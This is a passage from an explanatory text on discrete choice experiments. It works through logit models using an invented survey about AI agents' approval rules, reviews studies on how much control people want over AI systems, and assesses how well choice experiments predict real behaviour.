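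The value of control can also be measured in time. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians to choose between screening programmes that differed in how they used AI and how long results took. Screening in Australia is free, so the researchers used waiting time instead of price. Replacing one of the two specialists who read each mammogram with AI had a coefficient of −0.300, and each day of waiting had a coefficient of −0.030, so respondents would accept the replacement if results came ten days sooner. The same calculation gives 39 days for AI alone, but that figure extends a straight line far past the data, because waits in the survey ran from 2 to 14 days and two programmes could differ by at most 12. The usual wait is only two weeks, so it is safer to conclude that no possible speed-up would make AI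 alone acceptable to the average respondent. Prices in the travel survey ran from $5 to $25, so its $18 estimate is within the largest possible difference of $20, though not by much.

Using a single ratio also assumes that the tenth dollar matters as much to people as the first. The dental study tested this by estimating a separate effect for each cost level before using a straight line. If the effect of cost is curved, the value of control depends on what people already pay. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) gives a transport example with a curved price effect, where multiplying the value of one minute by 30 gives 6 units of money for a half-hour saving, but the correct value is about 8.2.

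### Scale

The logit formula above hides a parameter. In full, it is

Pᵢ = e^(σVᵢ) / (e^(σV₁) + e^(σV₂) + … + e^(σVₙ))

where σ is the scale. It is large when the measured attributes decide most choices and small when unobserved influences do. Choices reveal only the product of σ and the coefficients, so researchers set σ to 1 and the estimated coefficients absorb it.

For willingness to pay this does no harm. If scale doubles, the 0.9 becomes 1.8, the 0.05 becomes 0.10, and the ratio is still $18. In the shares, however, scale sits inside the exponent and does not cancel:

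| | Half the scale | Survey scale | Twice the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action | 34.5% | 34.5% | 32.0% |
| Asks only before spending | 40.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| Acts alone | 25.5% | 18.9% | 9.6% |
| Value of approval over spending | $18 | $18 | $18 |

A survey could therefore measure the value of control exactly and still predict badly how many people will let an agent spend money without asking. It's hard to say in advance whether the scale will rise or fall outside the survey. It may rise because people who bear the consequences compare agents more carefully than survey respondents do, or fall because they sign up in a hurry on a colleague's recommendation. Hess and colleagues point out that neither coefficients nor their ratios show how large an effect is in terms of behaviour. That requires predicted demand, which depends on the scale.

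Scale also complicates comparisons between groups. If beginners answer more erratically than experienced users, all their coefficients may be half as large. Their willingness to pay for approval would still be $18, so the smaller coefficients wouldn't show that they care less about control. If only the price coefficient is half as large, perhaps because the group is richer, willingness to pay doubles to $36. Comparing ratios of coefficients distinguishes these two cases.

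Few studies examine differences in scale. Of the 28 choice experiments on health AI in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, only one did. Some models include a "scale" parameter for this purpose, but Hess and Train (2017) warn against taking it at face value because it reflects every source of correlation between the coefficients. If people who value approval also tend to value an undo window, the parameter reflects that correlation too.

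### A near-duplicate approval rule

In a logit model, the ratio between the shares of two options depends only on those two. The agent that asks before spending stays 1.35 times as popular as the one that asks before every action, whatever other agents are offered. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Suppose a company adds a fourth agent, which asks before it spends more than one dollar. Hardly any flight or hotel costs less, so in practice it is the same product as the agent that asks before any spending, and it also gets a V of 0.3. The logit formula then predicts:

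| | Three agents | Four agents, logit | Four agents, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action | 34.5% | 23.5% | 34.5% |
| Asks only before spending | 46.6% | 31.8% | 23.3% |
| Asks before spending over $1 | not offered | 31.8% | 23.3% |
| Acts alone | 18.9% | 12.9% | 18.9% |

The last column shows what we would expect sensible people to choose. Those who like the spending rule divide between its two versions, and nobody else has a reason to switch. In the logit forecast, however, the share of users choosing the agent that acts alone falls by a third just because the menu has one more option. Gerard Debreu described this weakness in 1960, and permission menus are prone to it because their settings often differ only slightly. Splitting one setting in two could lower the forecast share of people who will do without approvals by six percentage points.

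McFadden and the economist Jerry Hausman devised a test in which the researcher estimates the model on all the options, then removes one and estimates it again on the people who chose one of the others. If the coefficients change systematically, the property does not hold. The travel survey cannot use this test on its three approval rules because each question shows only two agents, and removing one leaves no choice. The survey could instead test the property by showing one random group of respondents the three agents and another group all four. Under logit, the agent that asks before every action stays 0.74 times as popular as the original spending rule. If respondents treat the fourth agent as a duplicate of the spending rule, the ratio doubles to 1.48.

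Where the property fails, the researcher can use a nested logit model, which groups similar options into nests. Options in the same nest share some of their unobserved utility, so a new option takes most of its users from its own nest. If the two spending rules are in one nest and share almost all of their unobserved utility, the forecast approaches the last column of the table.

### Groups that want opposite things

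The coefficients so far describe an average respondent, but with people divided over prompts, the average may describe hardly anyone. Suppose the travel survey contains two groups with the same price coefficient of −0.05:

| | Control group (70%) | Hands-off group (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks only before spending | 0 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Acts alone | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
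| Value of approval over spending | $30 | −$10 | $18 |

The two groups' coefficients average to exactly those used above, but nobody in either group values approving the agent's spending at $18 a month. Seven in ten people would pay $30 a month to keep that approval, though the survey didn't test prices high enough to confirm this. The other three in ten, the hands-off group, would pay $10 to avoid it and $30 to avoid an agent that asks about everything.

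Using average coefficients changes the shares as well. The agent that acts alone is chosen by 10.0% of the control group and 54.7% of the hands-off group, or 23.4% overall, but putting the average coefficients into the formula gives 18.9%. A simple logit fitted to everyone's answers would produce somewhat different numbers, but it would still assign everyone the same value of control. A company that relied on it might drop the agent that acts alone as a niche product, even though it is the favourite of nearly a third of its customers.

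A latent class model is used to find such groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the software estimates each group's size and coefficients. Good estimates require several answers from each person. Before the survey, a random respondent has a 70% chance of belonging to the control group. If she picks approval over spending once when the price is equal, the chance rises to 83%. If she does so four times out of four, it rises to 98%.

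Pearce and colleagues found a split of this kind. On average, respondents disliked screening by AI alone, with a coefficient of −1.153. But one class, 40% of the sample, cared mainly about accuracy, and its coefficient was −0.097, too small to distinguish from zero. In another class, 42% of the sample, the coefficient was −2.957. A screening service that relied on the average would overestimate the first class's dislike of AI alone and underestimate the second's.

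In the remaining class, with 18% of the sample, the coefficient for AI alone was −9.003, three times that of the class with 42%. Comparing these raw coefficients is misleading because the smaller class also had a much larger coefficient for waiting. Dividing the coefficient for AI alone by the one for waiting gives about 51 days for the smaller class and 106 for the larger. Both figures lie far outside the waits in the survey, but they reverse the order suggested by the raw coefficients. The smaller class is also suspect because its coefficients imply that its members preferred less accurate AI. Latent class models can settle on a poor solution, so it helps to run them from many different starting values and check that each class makes sense.

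Mixed logit lets each coefficient vary from person to person along a continuous distribution, rather than dividing people into a fixed number of groups. *logitr* (2022), a guide to software for such models, explains that the predicted probability is then a weighted average of ordinary logit probabilities. Suppose the utility of having to approve the agent's spending, compared with letting it act alone, is normally distributed with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 27% of people then have a negative value and would prefer the agent that acts alone at the same price.

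The researcher has to assume a shape for the curve, and that assumption affects the results. Many studies use a lognormal distribution for the price coefficient, which allows only one sign. Using it for approval would rule out the possibility that anyone wants to be rid of prompts. A normal distribution for the price coefficient allows values close to zero. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by that coefficient, so the amounts can be absurd and their average may not exist. One remedy is to specify the distribution of willingness to pay directly. Hess shows that this is the same model as the original whenever the distributions match, so the differences in fit that studies often report between the two reflect the assumed curves.

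McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that mixed logit, as a family of models, can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) notes that the common version, in which utility is a weighted sum of the attributes, does not cover every pattern of choice. Variation in tastes also does not solve the near-duplicate problem by itself. If the fourth agent is added to the menu for the two invented groups, the predicted share for acting alone still drops from 23.4% to 17.2%, because the independence property holds within each group. To solve the problem, the researcher has to add an unobserved component that similar options share. Liang, Qian and colleagues used a model of this type, an error component logit, in *The Effects of Risk Preferences on Consumers' Reference-Dependent Choices for Autonomous Vehicles*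 to study choices among conventional, private self-driving and shared self-driving cars.

### What good fit can show

The most common measure of fit is McFadden's pseudo R², which SAS's *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics* defines by comparing two log-likelihoods:

pseudo R² = 1 − ln L / ln L₀

L is the likelihood of the estimated model, and L₀ is the likelihood of a model in which the attributes have no effect. The pseudo R² lies between 0 and 1, but it is not the percentage of choices the model predicts correctly. If the model without attributes gives both options in every question a 50% chance, a pseudo R² of 0.42 means that the full model gives the options people picked a geometric mean probability of about two-thirds. That would be a good result, showing that the attributes explain a lot of the answers. Pearce and colleagues report 0.417 but caution that respondents' stated preferences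 may differ from their true ones.

Holdout prediction is a stricter test. The researcher sets aside, say, two of each respondent's twelve questions, estimates the model on the other ten and predicts the answers to those two. A model that has only fitted quirks of the data will predict badly. Predicting the answers of respondents who were left out entirely is harder still, because none of their answers were used to estimate the model.

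Respondents' inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their choices. Pearce and colleagues repeated one question, and 74% of respondents gave the same answer both times. If each person's two answers varied independently around a fixed tendency, someone who knew every person's tendency could have predicted at most about 85% of the answers to that question. A hit rate of 80% in such a survey is therefore excellent, and a rate of 95% is a reason to check for questions with an obvious answer.

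But the held-out answers come from the same survey as the rest. If respondents overstate how much they would pay for control, they do so in all twelve questions, and the model's predictions will include the overstatement. Xhakollari and colleagues cite an estimate that people's stated values average three times their real ones. Nobody knows whether this applies to approval rules. If it did, approval over spending would be worth $6 instead of $18. The survey model would predict that 71% prefer the agent that asks before spending to the one that acts alone, and the held-out answers would match. With the price coefficient unchanged, the real figure would be 57%.

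Only later behaviour can expose an error like that, and few researchers check it. None of the health AI studies in the review compared stated choices with real ones, and just over half reported how well their model performed. In transport research, *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation* (Parady, Ory and Walker, 2020) found that 92% of studies published between 2014 and 2018 reported goodness of fit but only 18.1% reported any validation. Better fit does not guarantee better forecasts, even when all the data record real choices. *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data* (Dixit, Cats and colleagues, 2024) tested several models of how passengers choose routes. One that allowed for overlap between routes fitted the original period better but was not clearly better at predicting later journeys.

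McFadden tested his own model this way in the 1970s, before the BART rail system opened around San Francisco. His team surveyed travellers, forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work, and interviewed the same people again once it was running. The actual share was 6.2%, while the official forecast had been about 15%. But McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. Errors in a model of approval rules could cancel out in the same way, and the forecast might then fail when a company changed the price or the menu.

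## What people say they would hand over to AI

The travel survey is invented, but researchers have run real experiments on how people weigh control over an AI system against its usefulness to them. Most participants want some control but will give it up if the results are good enough. How good the results must be depends on the task. In simpler surveys, answers also depend on how the question is worded.

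### Control against better results

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen asked people to choose between an algorithm and a human expert as their decision-maker. For each option, the scenarios varied whether participants kept the final say and how good the result was likely to be. Each participant saw one of 16 scenarios and answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely the expert" to "definitely the algorithm", so the question was part choice and part rating. The abstract gives 841 participants, but the three samples in the paper (211, 210 and 210) add up to 631.

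In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. Raising the algorithm's expected return from 3% to 21% moved the average answer 2.40 points toward the algorithm, while letting participants keep control over its decision moved it 0.50 points. If preference rises in a straight line with the return, keeping control over the algorithm had the same effect as raising its return by about 4 percentage points (0.50 / 2.40 × 18 = 3.75). For the human expert, the same calculation gives about 6 percentage points.

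Another experiment asked participants about choosing a date instead of an investment. An algorithm or a human expert picked a partner with 75% or 95% accuracy, and participants either had the final say or did not. Control over the algorithm moved the average answer by 1.70 points, while the 20-point difference in accuracy moved it by 1.30. Control therefore had the same effect as about 26 percentage points of accuracy, so the average participant would prefer a matchmaker with 75% accuracy and the final say to one with 95% accuracy and no say. Whether the matchmaker was an algorithm or a human mattered less. When only the algorithm offered control, the average answer was 5.55, well on the algorithm's side, and when only the human did, it was 2.22.

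The remaining experiment repeated the investment question with real money. Participants received £1 to invest, and those who had chosen an agent that left them in control could still call off the investment and keep the pound. Better returns mattered about as much as before, but control no longer had a significant effect. Schaap and colleagues conclude that control is unimportant when the stakes are real, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. Estimates calculated from their variance tables put the value of control at about 0.3 points for the algorithm and 0.1 for the expert, each with a standard error of about 0.2. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, but the differences could be due to chance. The real stakes were also much lower than the imaginary ones, and people who let an algorithm invest £1 may still want the final say over a tenth of their income.

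In these experiments, the person who gives up control also gets the result, but a civil servant who hands a conversation to an AI system is deciding for somebody else. König and Weissmueller (2025) studied such decisions in *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence*, a preregistered choice experiment with 300 German civil servants and 3,000 observations. They tested how efficiency gains, the AI's features and the organisation's norms influenced decisions to delegate contact with clients that normally calls for empathy. Efficiency and norms had some effect, but the AI's ability to serve clients well mattered most. König and Weissmueller see this as a sign of public service motivation rather than a wish for less work. They may be right, but civil servants also know which answer looks better, and they can put clients first in a questionnaire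 without giving anything up.

In medicine, the person who keeps control is often a professional. The conjoint experiment *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* found that respondents were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit with a clinician than one without. An AI that performed as well as a general practitioner had nearly the same effect (19.1 points), and one that outperformed specialists had a larger one (32.5 points). Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11.1 points. A patient who wants a doctor present is asking for a second expert, unlike a traveller who wants to approve her own booking, so the clinician's 18.4 points are poor evidence that people want control over AI.

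None of these figures is a monetary value. *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment*, a choice experiment with 533 Australians, included both the AI's decision-making autonomy and the patient's out-of-pocket costs. Such a design can estimate the monetary value people place on the AI's autonomy, as the travel survey does for approval.

In the experiment closest to the agents that companies now sell, Paimann and colleagues collected 1,139 choices between prototype screens for a truck-loading agent. Replacing a simple loading indicator with details of the agent's status, next steps, data sources and reasoning raised the probability that respondents chose a screen by 38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 32 to 42). A warning on low-confidence recommendations added 22 points, while an option to stop or pause the agent added five. On this evidence,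 people who work with AI care more about seeing what an agent is doing than about being able to stop it. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because users who can't see what an agent is doing don't know when to stop it.

### What a rating leaves out

Before the experiment, Paimann and colleagues gave 22 professionals a paper survey about what makes an agent good to work with. Human control ranked first among eight principles, and 86% chose the ability to intervene, override or disengage as a top criterion. In the experiment, a stop button was worth less than a quarter as much as the warning message, so a product manager who had only the survey could overestimate the button's importance.

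The paper survey let people call many things important at once. In the experiment, the screen with the stop button often showed less information than the other one, and most people chose the information. Showing which one people prefer is the main advantage of a forced trade-off, but the experiment's lower number for the stop button isn't necessarily right. A stop button is easy to overlook on a prototype screen, and participants faced no real consequences, such as a truck leaving with the wrong load. The experiment also didn't test the most popular human-control criterion, which was that a human confirms critical decisions (95%).

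Ratings can cover far more tasks. Wheeler and colleagues described 45 uses of an agent to 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of them, one from each area of life, on how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could manage the whole task, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much people would pay for an automated version of the task.

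| Area of life | Average amount wanted (0–4) | Median one-off payment |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 |
| Workplace | 1.96 | $15 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 |

The two columns rank the areas differently. People wanted to hand over the most in travel but would pay only $5 for it, while they wanted to hand over less at work but would pay the most for it. People can rate an idea highly when it costs nothing and still not be willing to pay much for it. The stated amounts are also unreliable, because respondents could type in any number. About 29% of the answers were zero, and one was $200,000. A choice experiment avoids such answers by showing people a price and asking them to accept or reject it.

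An average rating can also hide disagreement, as an average coefficient can. The average rating for personal finance was near the middle of the scale, but 18.7% of the answers were "none" and 17.0% were "the entire amount". A product designed for the average respondent would suit neither group.

Ratings are least useful for explaining why people delegate. In Wheeler and colleagues' analysis, each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation. Raising trust might not raise delegation, though, because the same person gave both ratings within a few minutes and both may reflect a general liking for AI. People who had already used AI for a task wanted 0.16 points more automation, perhaps because the experience had won them over or perhaps because they were keen before they tried it. Concern about privacy had no independent association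 with desired automation, but nobody had to choose between an agent that reads their email and one that doesn't. A choice experiment avoids these problems because the researcher sets the agent's error rate and data access.

Ratings and choices sometimes agree. In the medical experiment, respondents chose between visits and rated their trust, and the two measures differed notably in only one case. AI as good as a general practitioner raised trust more than a clinician's presence did, although their effects on choices were almost the same.

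Covering many tasks matters most in research on work. Shao and colleagues (2025) examined 844 tasks in 104 US occupations, far more than a choice experiment could handle. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with the agent, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

For *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) adapted Shao's questions and had 202 US workers rate 171 tasks. The workers also rated how pointless each task felt, using a scale based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". An increase of one standard deviation in pointlessness was associated with a 0.39-point increase in desire for automation on a five-point scale. Workers also thought AI would need less collaboration from them on tasks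 they found more pointless.

People would give agents the work they dislike and keep the rest. The tasks that felt pointless to them included processing loan applications and reviewing legal documents. Ghia and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks can serve important functions. A loan officer may find the hundredth application of the month meaningless even though it matters to the applicant. If workers watch an agent less closely when the task is boring, some decisions with serious consequences for other people will get the least attention.

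### Approval and the task

Across these surveys, people are more willing to let an AI system do the work than to let it take the final step. The clearest numbers are about shopping and come from *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consulting firm Accenture based on a survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries. In the survey, 74% said they would have an agent carry out a specific instruction, such as returning a pair of shoes. Only 32% would let it choose a product within a budget if they approved the payment themselves, and 9% would let it buy on its own within set limits.

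The fall from 32% to 9% may have two causes. In the last arrangement the agent no longer needs approval, and it also decides when to buy something, whereas in the one before it the consumer has asked for a particular purchase. Some people may object to the agent shopping unprompted rather than to it paying without approval. A choice experiment could separate the two by offering an agent that buys without approval but only on request.

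Wheeler and colleagues looked for the same preference in people's own words. Respondents who wanted any automation described how the AI should do the task, which gave 2,156 usable answers. In 48.0% of these, the respondent asked the AI to do the task, and in 66.2% they asked it to help or advise. Some respondents wanted both. One wanted the AI to find free appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep final authority.

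Their own count makes this less certain, because only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override. The question didn't mention approval, so many respondents may have taken it for granted. Or most people may rarely think about approval until a survey raises it. That would be a problem for choice experiments, because a table with a row for the approval rule draws attention to something people might ignore when they set up a real agent.

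All the studies that compare tasks find large differences between them, but they rank the tasks differently. Travel came top in Wheeler and colleagues' ratings, while Wright and colleagues found that openness fell most steeply for travel and for lifestyle purchases, such as clothes and electronics, as the agent became more autonomous. This may be partly because "travel" covers very different decisions. Wright and colleagues interviewed a person in Hong Kong who was happy for an agent to handle plane tickets but wanted to choose the hotel room and airline seat personally, because the view and the position mattered. Wheeler and colleagues' travel tasks included help with the daily commute, where the view matters less.

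Stakes alone don't explain the differences. A bad investment can do more harm than a bad date, yet control mattered more in the dating experiment. Wright and colleagues suggest that people hand over choices that feel like a hassle, even complicated ones, and keep those that reflect who they are. This fits the dating result and the low ratings for mental health, and it would explain why the same person might delegate the weekly groceries but not a trip to the farmers' market. The explanation is less useful for forecasting, because the same purchase can be a hassle for one person and a pleasure for another.

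### The shopping polls

In 2026, several companies published estimates of how many consumers would let AI buy things for them. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found that at most 11% were willing to let AI make purchase decisions. Croud (2026), a marketing agency, reported that 69% of US consumers were open to AI buying without their approval in at least one category. According to Retail Insider's *Adyen report finds majority of U.S. shoppers open to AI making purchases* (2026), the payment company Adyen put the share at over half. Accenture's estimate was 9%.

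The firms that ran these polls sell advice, marketing or payment services to companies interested in AI shopping. ConsumerAffairs, reporting on the Croud poll, noted that the press release gave no detailed field dates or margin of error. Neither Croud's report nor Gartner's press release gives the exact question, so any comparison has to rely on the firms' descriptions of their results.

| Poll | Sample | What consumers would allow | Share |
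|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues (Accenture) | 25,590 people in 16 countries, January 2026 | An agent starts and completes purchases within set limits | 9% |
| Gartner | 322 US consumers, January 2026 | AI makes the purchase decision | At most 11%, in lower-stakes categories |
| Retail Insider (Adyen) | US shoppers, published January 2026 | AI handles the whole process, including the final purchase | Over half |
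| Croud | 2,000 US consumers, published July 2026 | AI buys without approval in at least one category | 69% |

Croud's total of 69% counts everyone who would accept an agent that buys without approval in at least one of ten categories. The share for each category was much lower, from 21% for new insurance to 27% for subscriptions. The average was 24%, so respondents accepted 2.4 of the ten categories on average. The total is higher than the share for any single category because different people accept different categories. It would have been 27% if the same people had said yes every time, and about 94% (1 − 0.76¹⁰) if each answer had been unrelated to the others. Adding an eleventh category to the questionnaire could only have raised the total, even if nobody's views had changed.

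For a typical category, then, Croud's figure is 24%, while Accenture's and Gartner's are roughly 10%. Accenture's figures for five types of purchase ranged from 7.0% to 12.5%. Chance cannot explain the remaining gap, since even Gartner's small sample has a margin of error of only about 3.5 percentage points at 11%.

One likely reason is that letting AI buy something is different from letting it decide what to buy. ConsumerAffairs describes an Amazon feature that automatically buys an item when its price falls to a level the customer has set, with 24 hours to cancel. A customer who uses it lets AI make a purchase without her approving the transaction, so she could answer yes to Croud's question. But she chose the product and the price herself, so she could also truthfully tell Gartner that she doesn't let AI make purchase decisions.

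What a question measures also depends on the answers it offers. When Wright and colleagues asked about individual steps of a purchase, respondents could say that they would handle the step themselves, work on it with the agent, let the agent do it but check before it acts, or leave it to the agent completely. This measures what people prefer, so someone who would tolerate an agent that never asks but would rather check will choose the third answer. A poll that only asks whether she is open to purchases without approval measures what she would tolerate, and she may well say yes.

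The better poll for forecasting depends on the product. If an app lets every new user choose an approval rule from a menu, the share who prefer to go without approval is probably the better guide. If approvals are off by default, everyone who finds that tolerable may leave them off, so the larger share who would tolerate it becomes relevant. A company could therefore cite either poll in good faith and badly misjudge its own customers.

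Differences in time and place appear to matter less. Adyen published its result in January 2026, the same month Gartner and Accenture ran their surveys, so a change in attitudes during the year can't explain why Adyen's figure was so much higher. Country makes some difference, since Croud found 69% in the US and 56% in the UK on the same measure. Accenture's survey covered 16 countries, including both.

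The polls' results are closer when people keep the final decision. In Accenture's survey, 32% would let an agent choose and then approve the payment themselves. In Croud's poll, between 31% and 41% would use instant checkout with approval, depending on the category. Gartner found 31% willing to let AI narrow down the options for household supplies and 28% for electronics. These are different services, so the similarity may be partly luck. The apparent value of approval still varies a lot. In Accenture's survey, the share of willing consumers is 23 percentage points higher with approval than without it, but in the average Croud category it is only about 12 points higher.

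Some answers suggest that respondents had no clear product in mind. In Croud's report, 23% of AI users were not comfortable at any price with instant checkout, where they would approve each purchase, compared with 19% for an agent that buys without approval. If both figures describe the same group, some people rejected the option with more control and accepted the one with less. Accenture's respondents also seem inconsistent. Only 9% would let an agent shop on its own, but 74% would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. Both answers can be sincere, since most people probably wouldn't let their best friend buy things for them without asking either.

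## How often choice experiments have predicted real choices

The shopping polls and most of the experiments on AI end when the respondent submits the questionnaire, so nobody learns whether people went on to choose as they said they would. Health researchers have sometimes asked people to choose between vaccinations or treatments, predicted from the answers who would accept a real offer, and then checked who did, often in medical records.

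Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025) combined these tests in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, a meta-analysis of research up to July 2024. They found only 14 studies, ten of which had enough individual-level data to pool. On average, the experiments correctly predicted the choices of 89% of the people who accepted an offer (the sensitivity; 95% confidence interval 77 to 95%) but only 52% of those who refused (the specificity; 32 to 72%). *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, an earlier meta-analysis by Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), pooled six studies and found almost the same sensitivity, 88%, but a specificity of only 34%.

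Suppose a clinic offers a health check to 1,000 people and 400 accept. With the 2018 figures, the experiment correctly predicts 352 of the acceptances (0.88 × 400). But it also predicts that 396 of the 600 people who refuse will accept (0.66 × 600). It therefore predicts 748 acceptances, and fewer than half of these are right. The 2025 figures give a better result:

| | 2018 figures | 2025 figures |
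|---|---|---|
| Predicted to accept | 748 | 644 |
| Of these, really accept | 352 (47%) | 356 (55%) |
| Predicted to refuse | 252 | 356 |
| Of these, really refuse | 204 (81%) | 312 (88%) |
| Correct predictions | 556 | 668 |

Even with the 2025 figures, the clinic would expect 644 people, but only 400 would come. Predicting that all 1,000 would refuse would be right for 600 of them. That is more than the experiment gets right with the 2018 figures, and not many fewer than it gets right with the 2025 figures.

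Quaife and colleagues conclude that predictions of acceptance are more reliable than predictions of refusal. That was true in their data, where 76% of people accepted. 81% of the predicted acceptances were right, compared with 49% of the predicted refusals. In the clinic example, predictions of refusal are more reliable because most people refuse. The same would happen with approval rules if few users switched their prompts off. Suppose 100 users in 1,000 do so, and an experiment has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. It will correctly identify 80 of them but wrongly predict that 180 other users will switch their prompts off, so fewer than a third of the users it predicts will do so actually will.

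High acceptance rates also make the experiments look better at prediction than they are. Of the 844 observations that Quaife and colleagues pooled, 638 were acceptances, so a rule that always predicted acceptance would have been right 638 times, while the experiments were right 636 times. In the counts that Zhang and colleagues report, the experiments were right 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the rule.

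### What improved accuracy

In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, sensitivity ranged from 28% to 99% and specificity from 6% to 94%. I², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, was 97% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity. Researchers therefore can't assume that a new experiment will perform like the average.

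Much of the improvement since 2018 comes from one research group. Three of the ten studies share an author, the health economist Esther de Bekker-Grob, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Without those three studies, sensitivity falls to 85% and specificity to 39%, which is close to the earlier estimate.

The two reviews also counted one study differently. In that study, Krucien and colleagues tested how well a choice experiment predicted which treatment French patients with sleep apnoea would use. Quaife and colleagues counted only three patients who did not take up a breathing device. The experiment had predicted one of them correctly, a specificity of 33%. Zhang and colleagues counted 81, apparently because they included patients who chose the other treatment. The experiment had predicted 51 of them correctly, a specificity of 63%.

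Zhang and colleagues looked for features associated with better predictions. Experiments on prevention, such as vaccination and screening, had higher sensitivity than those on treatment, perhaps because the decision is simpler. Experiments in clinical settings had higher specificity, and the researchers suggest this is because respondents there face the real decision. Specificity was also higher with a more flexible model that allows for differences in scale, tastes and how attractive people find refusal. Including more attributes or questions did not necessarily improve predictions.

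These comparisons are hard to interpret because the features occurred together. Only de Bekker-Grob's group used the flexible model, and it also contributed four of the eight results on prevention. The group's success may have come from the model, the simpler decisions, or something else the group does well.

### Right shares and wrong people

Muadthong and Kessomboon tested whether a choice experiment could predict who would accept a short conversation about alcohol with a pharmacist in Thailand. The experiment predicted that 54 of 162 people (33%) would accept, and 43 (27%) did. That forecast is useful for deciding how many pharmacists to train. But only 12 of the 54 people predicted to accept did so. Choosing 54 people at random would have found about 14 who accepted (54 × 43 / 162).

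The share was nearly right because the errors cancelled. The experiment wrongly predicted 42 acceptances and missed 31, so it was only 11 too high in total. The counts from Zhang and colleagues show how much luck this takes:

| Offer | People | Predicted to accept | Accepted | Accepted as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination (2019 study) | 418 | 256 | 263 | 246 |
| Hepatitis B vaccination of a newborn | 247 | 224 | 208 | 191 |
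| Chlamydia screening | 111 | 90 | 107 | 88 |
| Alcohol advice in a pharmacy | 162 | 54 | 43 | 12 |
| Heart health check in a pharmacy | 133 | 109 | 39 | 36 |

The flu experiment accurately predicted both the overall share who accepted and individual people's choices. The heart-check experiment correctly predicted nearly everyone who accepted, but only because it predicted that 82% of people would accept, when 29% did. In *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015) studied Dutch parents' decisions about hepatitis B vaccination. Their forecast of the vaccination rate was fairly close, about 6.5 percentage points too high, but it correctly predicted the choices of only six of the 39 families who did not vaccinate, so a health service using it to find hesitant parents would have missed most of them.

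When people turn off an AI agent's approval prompts, the risk can depend as much on who they are as on how many do it. Even an accurate forecast that 30% of programmers will let an agent run commands without approval is little help in estimating the risk if it doesn't distinguish experts from beginners.

Predicted shares can also be badly wrong. *Do patients' preferences prevail in hospital selection?* compared the stated and real choices of the same Dutch patients. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model predicted that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for high-quality care, but only 21.7% did. Most went to hospitals nearby. For cataract surgery, the model predicted 53.6% and the real share was 34.4%. Quality is easy to compare when a survey lists it in a table, but patients may have known much less about it when they chose a real hospital. The same could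 happen with an approval rule, which is prominent in a choice question but may be hard to find in an app's menus.

In *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening*, Brinkmann, Krüger and colleagues (2026) used a choice experiment to predict how many people in Germany would take part in bowel cancer screening. They report that the prediction agreed well with respondents' stated intentions, as about 77% said they planned to take part. They treat this as a check of external validity, but both figures come from the same questionnaire. Only about 27% of people with statutory insurance actually have a screening colonoscopy within ten years. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore advise using such experiments to predict relative differences in uptake rather than absolute levels.

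Hypothetical bias is only one possible reason for the German gap. About a quarter of the people who received the questionnaire returned it, and 56% of those in the analysis had already had a colonoscopy. The respondents may have been keener on screening than other people. If so, their answers could be accurate for them and still overstate the national figure. A survey about AI agents would have the same problem if it attracted AI enthusiasts.

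### How hypothetical bias varies

Choice experiments have performed worse in tests outside health. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* reviews 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. Seven of the ten health studies found little or no bias, but 12 of the 14 transport studies and 11 of the 18 consumer goods studies found significant bias. Results from environmental studies were mixed. Across all fields, nearly twice as many studies found bias as did not.

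Most of these studies compared choices in a hypothetical experiment with "real" choices in another experiment that had some money at stake. Only seven used records of choices people made in their daily lives, without a researcher's intervention.

Whether a study finds bias depends partly on what it measures. The review classes an experiment by Salampessy and colleagues on lifestyle programmes for diabetes patients as having little or no bias. But according to counts from Zhang and colleagues, it predicted 36 of the 41 acceptances and only 4 of the 13 refusals.

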